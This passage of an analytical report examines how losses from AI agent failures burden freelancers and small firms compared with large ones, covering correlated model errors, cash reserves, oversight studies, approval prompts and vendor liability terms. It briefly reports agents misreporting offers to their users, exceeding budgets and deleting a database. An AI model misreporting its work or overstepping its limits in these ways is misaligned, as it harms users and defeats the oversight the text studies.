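Buying from several vendors would help only to a limited extent, because their models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. Earlier research usually found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters. GPT-4o is now an old model, but progress may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Errors were also more similar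 among models from the same developer.

Paying invoices is very different from forecasting, so there is little reason to expect the same correlation. But if it did hold, and the firm had a second agent repeat every task as a check, both agents would fail on the same task about 77 times a year. If their failures were independent, that would happen about once every two years. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also warns that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, leaving a firm with less protection than it thinks it has.

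Shared failures narrow the gap between large and small users only in how predictable their losses are. The firm worth $50 million can pay $3.84 million, and it can try an update in one department before the others receive it. The freelancer has a 70% chance of two or more failures in the year of the faulty update, and has only $10,000 to cover them.

### What small users have in reserve

The $10,000 reserve is generous by the standards of real small firms. JPMorganChase's *Small business snapshot* (2026) covers 2.1 million American small businesses that bank with Chase. In 2025, the median firm had 17.6 cash buffer days, the number of days it could keep up its usual spending if no money came in.

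The median firm took in $125,200 that year, or $343 a day. If its spending about matched its revenue, 17.6 days of cash would be roughly $6,000, too little to cover one $8,000 failure. This estimate is rough because the firm with the median cash buffer may not have the median revenue. The figures also leave out credit and any money the owner keeps elsewhere.

Many firms have much less cash than the median. In an older JPMorgan Chase Institute report, *Small business cash liquidity in 25 metro areas*, half the firms had less than 15 days' cash and only 40% had more than three weeks'. People still quote a median of 27 days, which comes from the Institute's 2015 data, according to the SME Finance Forum. The samples differ, so these numbers don't show that cash buffers have shrunk.

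Owners often cover a firm's shortfall with their own money. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* reports that 64% of firms without employees that had financial difficulties used the owner's personal money to deal with them, compared with 54% of firms with employees. Firms chose whether to answer the survey, so the exact percentages may be off. For many freelancers, the business reserve and the household savings are the same money, so an agent's mistake at work can use up what they had set aside for the car.

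Household savings are thin too. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) asked American adults how they would pay an unexpected $400 bill. It found that 63% would use cash or its equivalent and 12% could not pay it at all. The 63% figure slightly understates what people have, since some would use a credit card to preserve their savings, and 70% could pay at least $500 from savings alone. Only 38% could pay $5,000 or more from savings alone, so at most 38% could cover the $8,000 failure that way.

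The same savings must also cover other emergencies. In the survey, 59% of adults had faced a major unexpected expense in the past year, most often a car repair. A second bill is harder to pay than the first, but the worked example leaves this out because it assumes the freelancer has a full reserve.

Freelancers also have less steady income from which to rebuild their savings. The Federal Reserve found that income varied from month to month for 58% of self-employed people and 28% of employees. Because their income varied, 22% of the self-employed had struggled to pay bills, compared with 10% of employees. The self-employed tend to earn less, but they were still more likely to struggle after the researchers adjusted for income. *A Risky Venture* (DeBacker, Panousi and Ramnath, 2023), which used American tax returns from 1987 to 2018, found that business income is much riskier than wages and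 more prone to extreme changes. An agent that offends a freelancer's main client may therefore cause a loss and also remove the income that would have covered it.

### Do 60% of small firms close after a cyberattack?

A well-known claim says that 60% of small firms close within six months of a cyberattack, which sounds plausible given such thin reserves. If it were true, it would be good evidence that small firms can't survive sudden technical losses, including those from agent failures, which can also destroy data and stop a business without warning.

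The claim has no known source. Nextgov's *How a Fake Cyber Statistic Raced Through Washington* (2017) traces it to a September 2011 Business Insider article by Ramon Ray, who credited the antivirus company Symantec with a different statistic and then gave the 60% figure without a citation. A month later, the National Cyber Security Alliance, an awareness group, linked to Ray's article in a press release. The figure eventually appeared in one of the group's infographics, attributed to Symantec, and from there it reached two bills in Congress and the testimony of a Federal Trade Commissioner. Symantec told Nextgov the number was not based on its research. Ray thought he had got it from an expert whose name he could no longer remember.

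The National Cybersecurity Alliance has since said, in its *National Cyber Security Alliance Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic*, that the 60% figure did not come from its research, and has asked people to stop using it. Companies selling IT services to small firms still put it on their websites, according to MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die* (2026).

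Sanabria's *Myths and Lies in InfoSec* (2023) argued that the available evidence goes against the claim that 60% of small firms close after a breach. According to MSP Success, the security researcher has since documented 35 businesses over a 25-year period that appear to have closed mainly because of a cyber incident. Rankiteo's *Knights of Old*, a blog summary of his August 2026 talk, compares the claim with Verizon's yearly report, which counted 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized firms in the 12 months to October 2025. If 60% of those firms had closed, there would have been 4,291 closures in that period alone.

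Sanabria's list must be incomplete, because a shop with three employees can close without any newspaper explaining why. But he would have to be missing thousands of closures every year for the 60% claim to be true. Surveys give higher figures than his list. Bitdefender's *Data breaches force 10% of small company victims out of business* cites a survey for the National Cyber Security Alliance in which 10% of affected small firms went out of business and 25% filed for bankruptcy, though a survey probably reaches few people at firms that no longer exist. BetaNews' *1 in 5 SMBs could be put out of business* reports that nearly a third of small firms told VikingCloud, a security company, that they expected an attack costing less than $10,000 to close them, which doesn't show how many firms have actually closed.

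Those owners may be wrong about closing, even if they reported their bank balances accurately. A firm with $6,000 in cash can cover an $8,000 loss by borrowing, asking suppliers to wait or using the owner's savings. Most small firms probably survive a single bad agent failure this way. But the owner may spend years repaying the money, which a count of closures wouldn't show.

### The case that large firms have more to lose

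In the worked example, the large firm loses $800,000 a year and the freelancer $4,000, so one could reasonably say that large firms have the bigger problem. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, of whom 81% had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging software, ran the survey. The survey counted incidents rather than money lost and did not include small firms, so it can't show which group loses more.

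A larger total loss doesn't by itself make the firm's burden heavier, because the firm also gets 200 times as much work from the agent. The argument that large firms bear the heavier burden is stronger if they give agents wider access, so that their worst failures are far more expensive. Suppose one in every thousand of the firm's failures costs $5 million instead of $8,000, perhaps because an agent with access to the whole payroll pays everyone twice and the firm can't recover all the money. Such a failure would happen about once a decade. It would raise the firm's expected loss to $1.3 million a year, with a standard deviation of 122% of that amount, close to the freelancer's 141%. Pooling does little to make yearly losses predictable when one failure is this rare and large, so the firm would have to rely on its wealth, or on controls that stop any one agent from moving so much money.

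Small firms may also have less to repair. Stokel-Walker notes that old company software often contains years of undocumented connections that only a few experienced engineers understand. A freelancer with one folder of documents has no such software to repair. If restoring the folder costs $500, the freelancer loses much less than the example suggests. This advantage disappears when the folder has no backup, or when the loss is a missed deadline or a payment to the wrong person.

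Refusing to use agents also has a cost. Suppose the agent saves the freelancer an hour of work worth $60 on each task. The expected loss and the risk premium total about $43, so a freelancer with $100,000 in wealth gains $17 a task by using the agent, and should not avoid it just because a large firm can use it more safely. If the agent saved only $42 a task, the firm would still gain by using it, but the freelancer would not. Small users should therefore turn down some jobs for agents that large firms can sensibly accept. The cost of checking the agent's work increases the number of jobs they should turn down, because it is harder to spread over 100 tasks than over 20,000. Turning down these jobs can also reduce the freelancer's income if competitors who can bear the risk do the same work for less.

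### When the user cannot pay

A freelancer with $10,000 can't pay $16,000. Suppose that both failures in a bad year harmed clients, who are each entitled to $8,000. The freelancer hands over the whole reserve and the clients lose the other $6,000 between them. If the freelancer can never pay more than $10,000 in a year, the average shortfall over all years is

(7.6% × $6,000) + (1.2% × $14,000) + (0.2% × $22,000) + smaller terms ≈ $670,

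using unrounded probabilities for exactly two, three and four failures. About a sixth of the freelancer's expected loss of $4,000 therefore falls on other people.

How much of a loss an owner must pay depends on the legal form of the business. Someone who trades in their own name usually owes business debts personally, so clients can pursue their savings and future income, at least until bankruptcy. The owner of a limited company can often let the company fail and keep their own savings. This leaves more of the loss with the company's creditors, who may include a landlord or supplier with no connection to the agent. An owner who expects to avoid paying for a large loss also has less reason to pay for precautions against it.

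Cyber incidents give some idea of how this happens. According to Rankiteo, most of the 35 failed businesses had fewer than ten employees and closed within two weeks. One was an IT provider in Oregon that shut down in 2019 after ransomware spread from its systems to the dental practices it served. Another, American Medical Collection Agency, collapsed the same year after exposing millions of records, and people then sued its clients too, including the laboratory company LabCorp.

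## Who notices that an agent has gone wrong?

An owner has to notice a loss before they can stop it, reverse it or claim compensation for it. Loud failures are easy to notice because something visibly breaks. Crane knew within minutes that PocketOS had lost its database. A silent failure leaves everything looking normal. The agent accepts a worse price than it could have got, applies the wrong tax rate or overlooks a clause in a contract, and then reports that the job is done.

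The cost of a silent error usually depends on how long it lasts. Suppose an agent runs the checkout of a small online shop and charges 5% sales tax where the law requires 8%. On a $100 order, the shop collects $3 too little, which it still owes to the tax office. At 100 such orders a week, the mistake costs $300 if the owner finds it after a week, $3,900 after three months and $15,600 after a year. It also becomes harder to repair, because the owner might ask 100 recent customers for the missing $3 but would be unlikely to ask 5,200.

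Regular reviews shorten the delay, though less than one might expect if the reviewer often misses things. If the owner reviews the books every T weeks, and each review has a probability q of exposing the error, the error lasts on average

T × (1/q − ½) weeks.

With a perfect monthly review (q = 1), the wrong tax rate stays in place for about two weeks and costs the shop $650. If the owner spots the error only 40% of the time, it lasts almost nine weeks and costs $2,600. Reviewing every week at the same 40% cuts the cost to $600, so frequent, unreliable checks can work as well as infrequent, perfect ones. The formula assumes that each review is equally likely to catch the error, which is optimistic because someone who has overlooked a tax rate once will probably overlook it again.

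Some silent errors cause their losses all at once instead of growing steadily. If an agent misses the cancellation clause in a software contract, its user loses nothing until the deadline passes, and then owes another year's fees.

### The price of monitoring

A large firm can buy a system that logs every action, compares payments with orders and alerts someone to unusual patterns. Most of the cost is for setup and maintenance, so the total hardly depends on how many tasks the agent does. If the system costs $30,000 a year, the firm with 20,000 tasks in the earlier example would pay $1.50 a task, while the freelancer with 100 tasks would pay $300 a task.

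The expected loss in that example was $40 a task. The firm's system therefore pays for itself if it prevents 4% of the losses, while the freelancer would be $260 a task worse off even if the system prevented all of them. A user would need to run 750 tasks a year to break even on a system that prevented every loss, and 1,500 on one that prevented half.

The cost of reading the agent's work, by contrast, rises with the number of tasks. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs either a firm or a freelancer $10, and it is worth doing if it prevents more than a quarter of the expected loss. A freelancer can afford that, provided people are good enough at spotting errors.

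The vendor could also build monitoring into the agent and divide the fixed cost among its customers. A cost of $30,000 a year comes to $3 each for 10,000 subscribers.

### Confirmation prompts, spending limits and undo

The simplest built-in check is a prompt that asks the user to approve an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but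 about 5% after answering 50 prompts.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it had decided to make that check the default. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so a business owner might take more care, though Grigorev also approved the command that deleted his students' work.

The automated check is a rare case of small users getting monitoring at a vendor's expense. Anthropic turned it on for individual and team subscribers at no extra charge, while enterprise customers could at first choose whether to use it. However, the check targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it mainly prevents failures that are easy to notice and would not flag a 5% tax rate.

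Users seem to pay more attention when asked about the work as a whole. They rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presented for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind, but people clearly read the plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight was preventive. They set controls in advance and planned the work with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing its results.

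A user who just goes along with the agent adds little to the result either. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations for *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. In some of them, the agent could consult a user, played by another language model. Agents with an involved user earned 13.7% more on average, but the gain disappeared when the user sent only messages such as "I'll leave it to you". In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misbehaved towards the user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. A real user who relies on the agent's summary could approve a deal the other side never offered.

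A spending limit works even if the user notices nothing, as long as a bank or card company enforces it. A limit written into the agent's instructions is weaker. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buying agents a budget and told them to reject any deal above it. The worst of nine models broke its budget 11.8% of the time and the best 0.4%. All nine models are now old. The experiment also showed a problem with generous limits, because some agents revealed a high budget to the seller and ended up paying more than the listed retail price. A user may do better to set a firm cap at the bank and give the agent a lower target. Neither the cap nor the target will reveal a bad price within the limit.

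Most of what agents do can in principle be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. But if each task took 100 actions and the irreversible ones were scattered at random, 55% of tasks would include at least one. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the true share would be lower. Many systems also limit how long an action can be undone (Railway allows 48 hours), and an error can easily go unnoticed for longer than that.

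### Getting a worse deal without knowing it

A user whose agent overpays still receives the goods and never sees the better deal another agent would have struck. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some evidence on whether people notice. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them.

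Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The participants did not know that the models differed, or which version would lead to a real exchange of goods.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

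The participants then rated their deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but 28 people are too few to show it. With many more participants, the share preferring Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 76%, and 76% would mean that many of them could tell the difference. A deal can also seem fair to someone who would have liked a better one, and $2.50 is a small amount to be upset about. Still, these participants could compare the results of all four markets before ranking them, which ordinary users cannot do. They could also see the more obvious mistakes,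 such as when one agent bought its user the same snowboard that he already owned.

Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weaker agent costs when the stakes are higher, though without human participants. Their agents bargained over real cars, electronics and houses. Compared with deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more and sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less. These figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing of models completed, and the houses dominate the averages. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), a later study of frontier models, reports that such exploitative patterns persist despite advances in the models.

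A firm that buys often can detect an average overpayment of 2% from its records. Suppose the prices it pays normally have a standard deviation of 20% around a fair benchmark. The average over n purchases then has a standard deviation of 20% ÷ √n, which falls to 1% after 400 purchases. An overpayment of 2% is twice that, which is enough to justify investigating. A firm with 20,000 purchases a year makes 400 in about a week, while a freelancer with 100 a year needs four years. The firm still needs a benchmark and someone to check prices against it, but even a freelancer who checked every day would learn very little from so few purchases.

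The user's instructions can also produce a worse deal. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write a strategy for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, which left $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus that depended on their agents' share, and could test their instructions as often as they liked. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, which sells simulated customers, reports a sample of 299 people, plus another 304 who bargained for themselves.

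Outcomes varied at least as much among the agents as among the people who bargained directly. Personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a better model made little difference. Anthropic found nearly the opposite in its office market, where the model mattered and telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. This may be partly because Anthropic's participants gave a short interview, while those in the car experiment were paid to write a whole strategy. Someone who sees only the final price can't tell whether a bad deal came from the instructions, the model or a stubborn seller.

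### How well people check an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people catch silent errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

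Participants readily found the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones, or 39%, close to the 40% assumed for the online shop. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they took was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though part of the difference must be time spent on the repair.

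A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but the result suggests that as agents improve and visible failures become rarer, people will get fewer reminders to check, and silent errors will be more likely to come after a long run of good work.

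More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had just six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a much larger study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, also found that knowledge of the task matters. Novices achieved a success confirmed by the session record, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. However, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it counted correcting the agent as a sign of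 expertise. A session with an undetected error could also count as a success.

Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns in which they interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, where people stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who have turned off approvals can only object by interrupting, so interruptions would increase somewhat even if they paid no more attention than before. The data also cover only the problems users reacted to, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

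### Expertise and firm size are different things

None of these studies compared small firms with large ones, and their beginners can't be treated as small users or their experts as large ones. A furniture restorer knows what good timber costs and may reject an order that a purchasing clerk at a large company would approve. The restorer also has good reason to check, because he pays for the mistake himself. Anthropic's study of expertise gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong. The study counts this accountant as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached confirmed success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%, a much smaller gap than the one between novices and everyone else.

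Employees of large firms miss silent errors too, as Deloitte's reviewers did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to work with a web-browsing agent. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Although all the participants were familiar with agents, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure.

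The researchers then ran a second study, also with 12 employees, to test whether summaries of the agent's work made errors easier to find. The most successful of three formats, a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people recognise 65% of wrong answers, compared with 39% for a flowchart of the agent's steps. People often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A third study tested a new interface based on these results. Its 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A large firm could spend a lot on such an interface and get faster reviews, but still make almost as many mistakes.

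Sole traders are probably at a disadvantage mainly because they must check so many kinds of work. A restorer who can judge a timber order must also judge a tax return and an insurance form, and may know little about either. A large firm can send each document to someone who knows the subject, though it doesn't always.

A large firm can also ask two people to check the same work. If each catches 39% of silent errors independently, together they catch 63%. But some errors are hard for everybody. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. If half the errors were at each extreme, one reviewer would catch about 42% and two would catch 55%, rather than the 66% expected if they caught errors independently.

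A freelancer could use another agent as the second reviewer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy get today from lawyers, brokers and assistants, including comparing prices and challenging unfair charges. An agent that did this well would considerably reduce the freelancer's disadvantage. The paper offers no evidence of how many errors such an agent would catch, and two agents built on similar models may miss the same errors, so the second should also check an independent record such as the bank statement.

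## What do vendors' contracts promise when an agent fails?

Whether a vendor must pay for an agent's expensive error depends first on the terms the user accepted when signing up. These usually start with a warranty, a promise about how well the product works, or a disclaimer of any such promise. They then exclude liability for certain kinds of loss and set a liability cap, the most the vendor will pay in total. Some also contain an indemnity, a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs if a named event occurs.

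This section describes the terms for the United States. Most of these clauses apply only as far as the law permits, and their wording doesn't settle whether a court would enforce them.

### The plan decides which contract applies

A freelancer who uses an agent for work may still be on consumer terms. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they are used for coding, and its commercial terms to the Team and Enterprise plans and the API. A bookkeeper who uses Pro to prepare clients' accounts therefore has the same contract as someone who uses it for personal tasks.

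The main contracts for individuals are OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anysphere's *Terms of Service* covers people who sign up on their own for Cursor (now called Grok Build), the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Businesses get a services agreement from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*. The table shows what each vendor offers before any negotiation.

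| Terms | Date | Most the vendor pays | Warranty of quality | Indemnity from the vendor | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 1 January 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None | None | Arbitration or small-claims court, no class actions |
| Anthropic, individuals | 8 October 2025 | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None | None | Courts in San Francisco |
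| Anysphere, self-service | 3 September 2026 | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None | None | Courts in two Texas counties, no class actions |
| OpenAI, business | May 2025 | 12 months' fees | Works as documented | Intellectual property claims | Arbitration |
| Anthropic, business | 17 June 2025 | 12 months' fees | None | Intellectual property claims | Arbitration in San Francisco, no class actions |
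| Anysphere, business | In force 4 December 2026 | 12 months' fees | Works largely as documented | Intellectual property claims | Courts in two Texas counties, no class actions |

In OpenAI's May 2025 business terms, the liability cap does not apply to gross negligence (roughly, extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. Anysphere makes the same exceptions for businesses. Anthropic's commercial cap has no such exception and expressly covers negligence. OpenAI has since reissued its terms. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of online terms, dates the newer ones to 1 January 2026 and shows that they still lift the cap in some cases. The date for Anysphere's self-service terms also comes from ConductAtlas.

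Business customers get somewhat better terms than individuals, though not in every respect. For example, a business that signed up last month can claim at most one month's fees, while an individual who has never paid could in principle claim $100.

The caps can be lower for beta products, which vendors release for testing before they are finished. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, in force in November 2026, a business can recover at most $1,000 or 12 months' fees for a beta service, whichever is less, and gets no indemnity. OpenAI and Anysphere accept no liability for betas. An owner who tries an agent feature in its first few weeks has reason to check whether it is labelled a beta.

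### Who answers for what the agent does

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, has a section on agents. The user chooses what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for supervising it and for its actions, including any purchases. If the agent pays the wrong amount, the user must promptly report the error to the bank or payment provider. The section applies to both individuals and businesses, and overrides a customer's main agreement where the two conflict.

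Anthropic likewise makes individuals responsible for "all Actions" and warns that they may not "operate as you intended". It also tells users not to rely on an action without independently confirming that it is accurate. A user can follow this sensible advice and still miss most silent errors, as the participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did.

Under Anysphere's terms for Cursor, anyone who turns on the feature that runs code without asking first assumes all the resulting risks, including outages and lost data. The clause has the same wording for businesses as for people who sign up on their own, so a company on the business agreement is no better protected here than a freelancer. The user also bears the risk of relying on the code that Cursor suggests. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Anysphere added this second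 rule in June 2025.

Hosting companies take a similar position. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, has told customers of its marketplace that they are bound by the actions of third-party tools they authorise, which would presumably include any agent they connect. Railway's *Terms of Service* includes a cap on damages, arbitration and a class-action waiver. Its databases come without a service-level agreement (a promise to meet a stated standard, such as 99.9% availability), though customers can ask the sales team for one. Railway advises customers to set up backups and practise restoring them, as Grigorev now does.

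A loss like Crane's at PocketOS may therefore involve three companies, each with its own terms. The coding agent's vendor can cite the user's settings, the model's developer may have no contract with the user, and the host can reply, as Railway did, that the command came with a valid token. A user with a good case against one of them would still have to work out which one, and a large firm has lawyers who can do that.

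### Lost data and lost profits

Vendors often refuse to pay for the losses that an agent is most likely to cause, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026). Its examples include profits lost because an agent set the wrong price, customers lost after an error, and a database deleted by a coding agent.

Vendors' contracts usually exclude liability for "indirect" or "consequential" losses. Lawyers disagree about where these begin, but roughly, a direct loss follows immediately from the failure, while an indirect one depends on the customer's particular circumstances. If an agent deletes a shop's order records, the fee for a specialist to restore them might be a direct loss, and the sales the shop misses that week are more likely to be indirect. Several vendors avoid this dispute by naming the losses they exclude. Anthropic's commercial terms list lost data, profits, revenue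 and goodwill, and OpenAI's terms for individuals list lost profits, goodwill and data.

Anysphere goes further with businesses, excluding liability for lost data, revenue and profits even when the loss is direct, and leaving backups to the customer. Its self-service terms don't mention data in the equivalent clause, so a freelancer who had left automatic execution off might have a slightly better argument for compensation than a company would. But the freelancer could recover at most about $120, because the terms cap liability at six months' fees.

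Anthropic's consumer terms have the broadest wording. They exclude liability for direct losses as well as indirect ones, and they also cap liability at six months' fees or $100. Taken literally, the exclusion leaves nothing for the cap to limit, so the cap presumably matters where the law does not let a company disclaim everything.

### Indemnities cover copyright, mostly

The indemnities that OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere give businesses cover only claims about intellectual property, such as a publisher's complaint that an agent copied its text. The bookkeeper therefore can't use one to make the vendor pay the $2,500 that the furniture restorer is claiming over the wrong tax return and the resulting penalty.

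Even these indemnities have conditions. OpenAI will not pay if the customer ignored its safety features, modified the output, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe someone's rights. The promise to cover output applies to API customers and Enterprise plans but not to ChatGPT Business, even though the same section of the service terms also applies to Business users.

OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt the indemnity from their liability caps, so for a business that qualifies, it can be worth far more than the cap. A company that pays Anthropic $240 a year could in principle have a $200,000 copyright judgment paid in full, but it could recover at most $240 if the same agent emptied its bank account.

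Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal costs from their use of the service. If the restorer sued Anthropic as well as the bookkeeper, Anthropic could ask the bookkeeper to pay for its defence. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations, but a freelancer who works through a consumer account could well count as a business.

Railway is a partial exception. Under its enterprise agreement, each side indemnifies the other for third-party damages as well as intellectual property claims. This indemnity could matter to a company whose own customers lose data, depending on which events trigger it. The agreement does not cover customers on the Hobby plan.

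### A $20,000 loss on a $20 plan

Take a business that has paid $20 a month for a year when its agent makes an error that costs $20,000. Under a cap of 12 months' fees, the most it could recover is

12 × $20 = $240,

or 1.2% of the loss. A cap of six months' fees would leave it with $120. If it had signed up only three months earlier, a 12-month cap without a $100 minimum would give it $60. And if the whole $20,000 was lost profit, the contract would normally entitle it to nothing.

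The business would also have to show that the vendor had broken a promise or a legal duty, which is hard when the product was sold "as is". If the business puts its chance of winning at one in four, the claim is worth $60 on average. Ten hours spent collecting logs and filling in forms would cost $600 at the bookkeeper's rate of $60 an hour, so the owner would lose $360 even after winning the full $240. A lawyer's fees, at $300 an hour, would reach $240 in 48 minutes.

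The rules for disputes affect how much effort a claim takes. OpenAI lets individuals use small-claims court, where people commonly appear without a lawyer. Otherwise they must go to arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge, unless they opt out within 30 days of creating the account. They must first spend up to 60 days trying to settle the matter informally. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal fees unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023, since replaced, were less generous to businesses, requiring whoever started an arbitration to pay all the filing fees.

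Anthropic's consumer terms send individuals to the courts of San Francisco, which is inconvenient for most people with $120 at stake. But the terms don't bar class actions, which may help customers more than a nearby court would. Ten thousand subscribers with $120 claims would have $1.2 million at stake together, enough to interest a law firm. OpenAI and Anysphere require each customer to claim separately, though OpenAI allows similar claims brought by the same lawyers to go to one arbitrator in batches of up to 50. A full batch of $240 claims would total $12,000.

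Someone whose agent sent money to the wrong place will usually do better to contact their bank before the vendor. The bank isn't a party to the vendor's terms, so the vendor's liability cap doesn't limit how much the bank can return.

### How common these terms are

Broader counts suggest that liability caps are normal beyond these six contracts from three vendors, which could be unrepresentative. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, reported through Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability. Only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% of AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. By these measures, the business terms of OpenAI and Anysphere are better than most.

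These figures are more than a year and a half old, and TermScout has a commercial interest in showing that contracts differ. ConductAtlas files OpenAI's liability cap under a type of clause that it finds on 281 of 343 platforms, or 82%. The other examples it gives are general refusals of liability, including one from Teladoc, a medical service, so the category is much broader than caps and extends well beyond AI. Both counts still fit the view that AI vendors adopted the software industry's ordinary contract habits, which developed when software did what its user clicked on.

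A small user's agent often comes from a small vendor that built it on another company's model. If the vendor buys the model under Anthropic's commercial terms, the uncapped indemnity may protect it against an intellectual property claim. But if the model makes an expensive mistake, the vendor can recover at most 12 months' fees from Anthropic. It could promise its own customers more, but it would have to pay the difference itself.

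### What a large customer can bargain for

These are starting terms, and a large enough customer can change them. Clifford Chance advises businesses to ask for higher caps, broader indemnities, protection for important kinds of loss, and rights to audit the agent and have its decisions explained. It thinks customers who pay substantial sums or already buy a lot from the supplier are likely to get better terms, but warns that these may not be available for off-the-shelf tools. Negotiated contracts are rarely public, so the evidence is mostly what lawyers say, and lawyers earn fees from negotiating. Their claim that bigger customers get better terms is still plausible, because few vendors would pay a lawyer to discuss changes to a $20 subscription.

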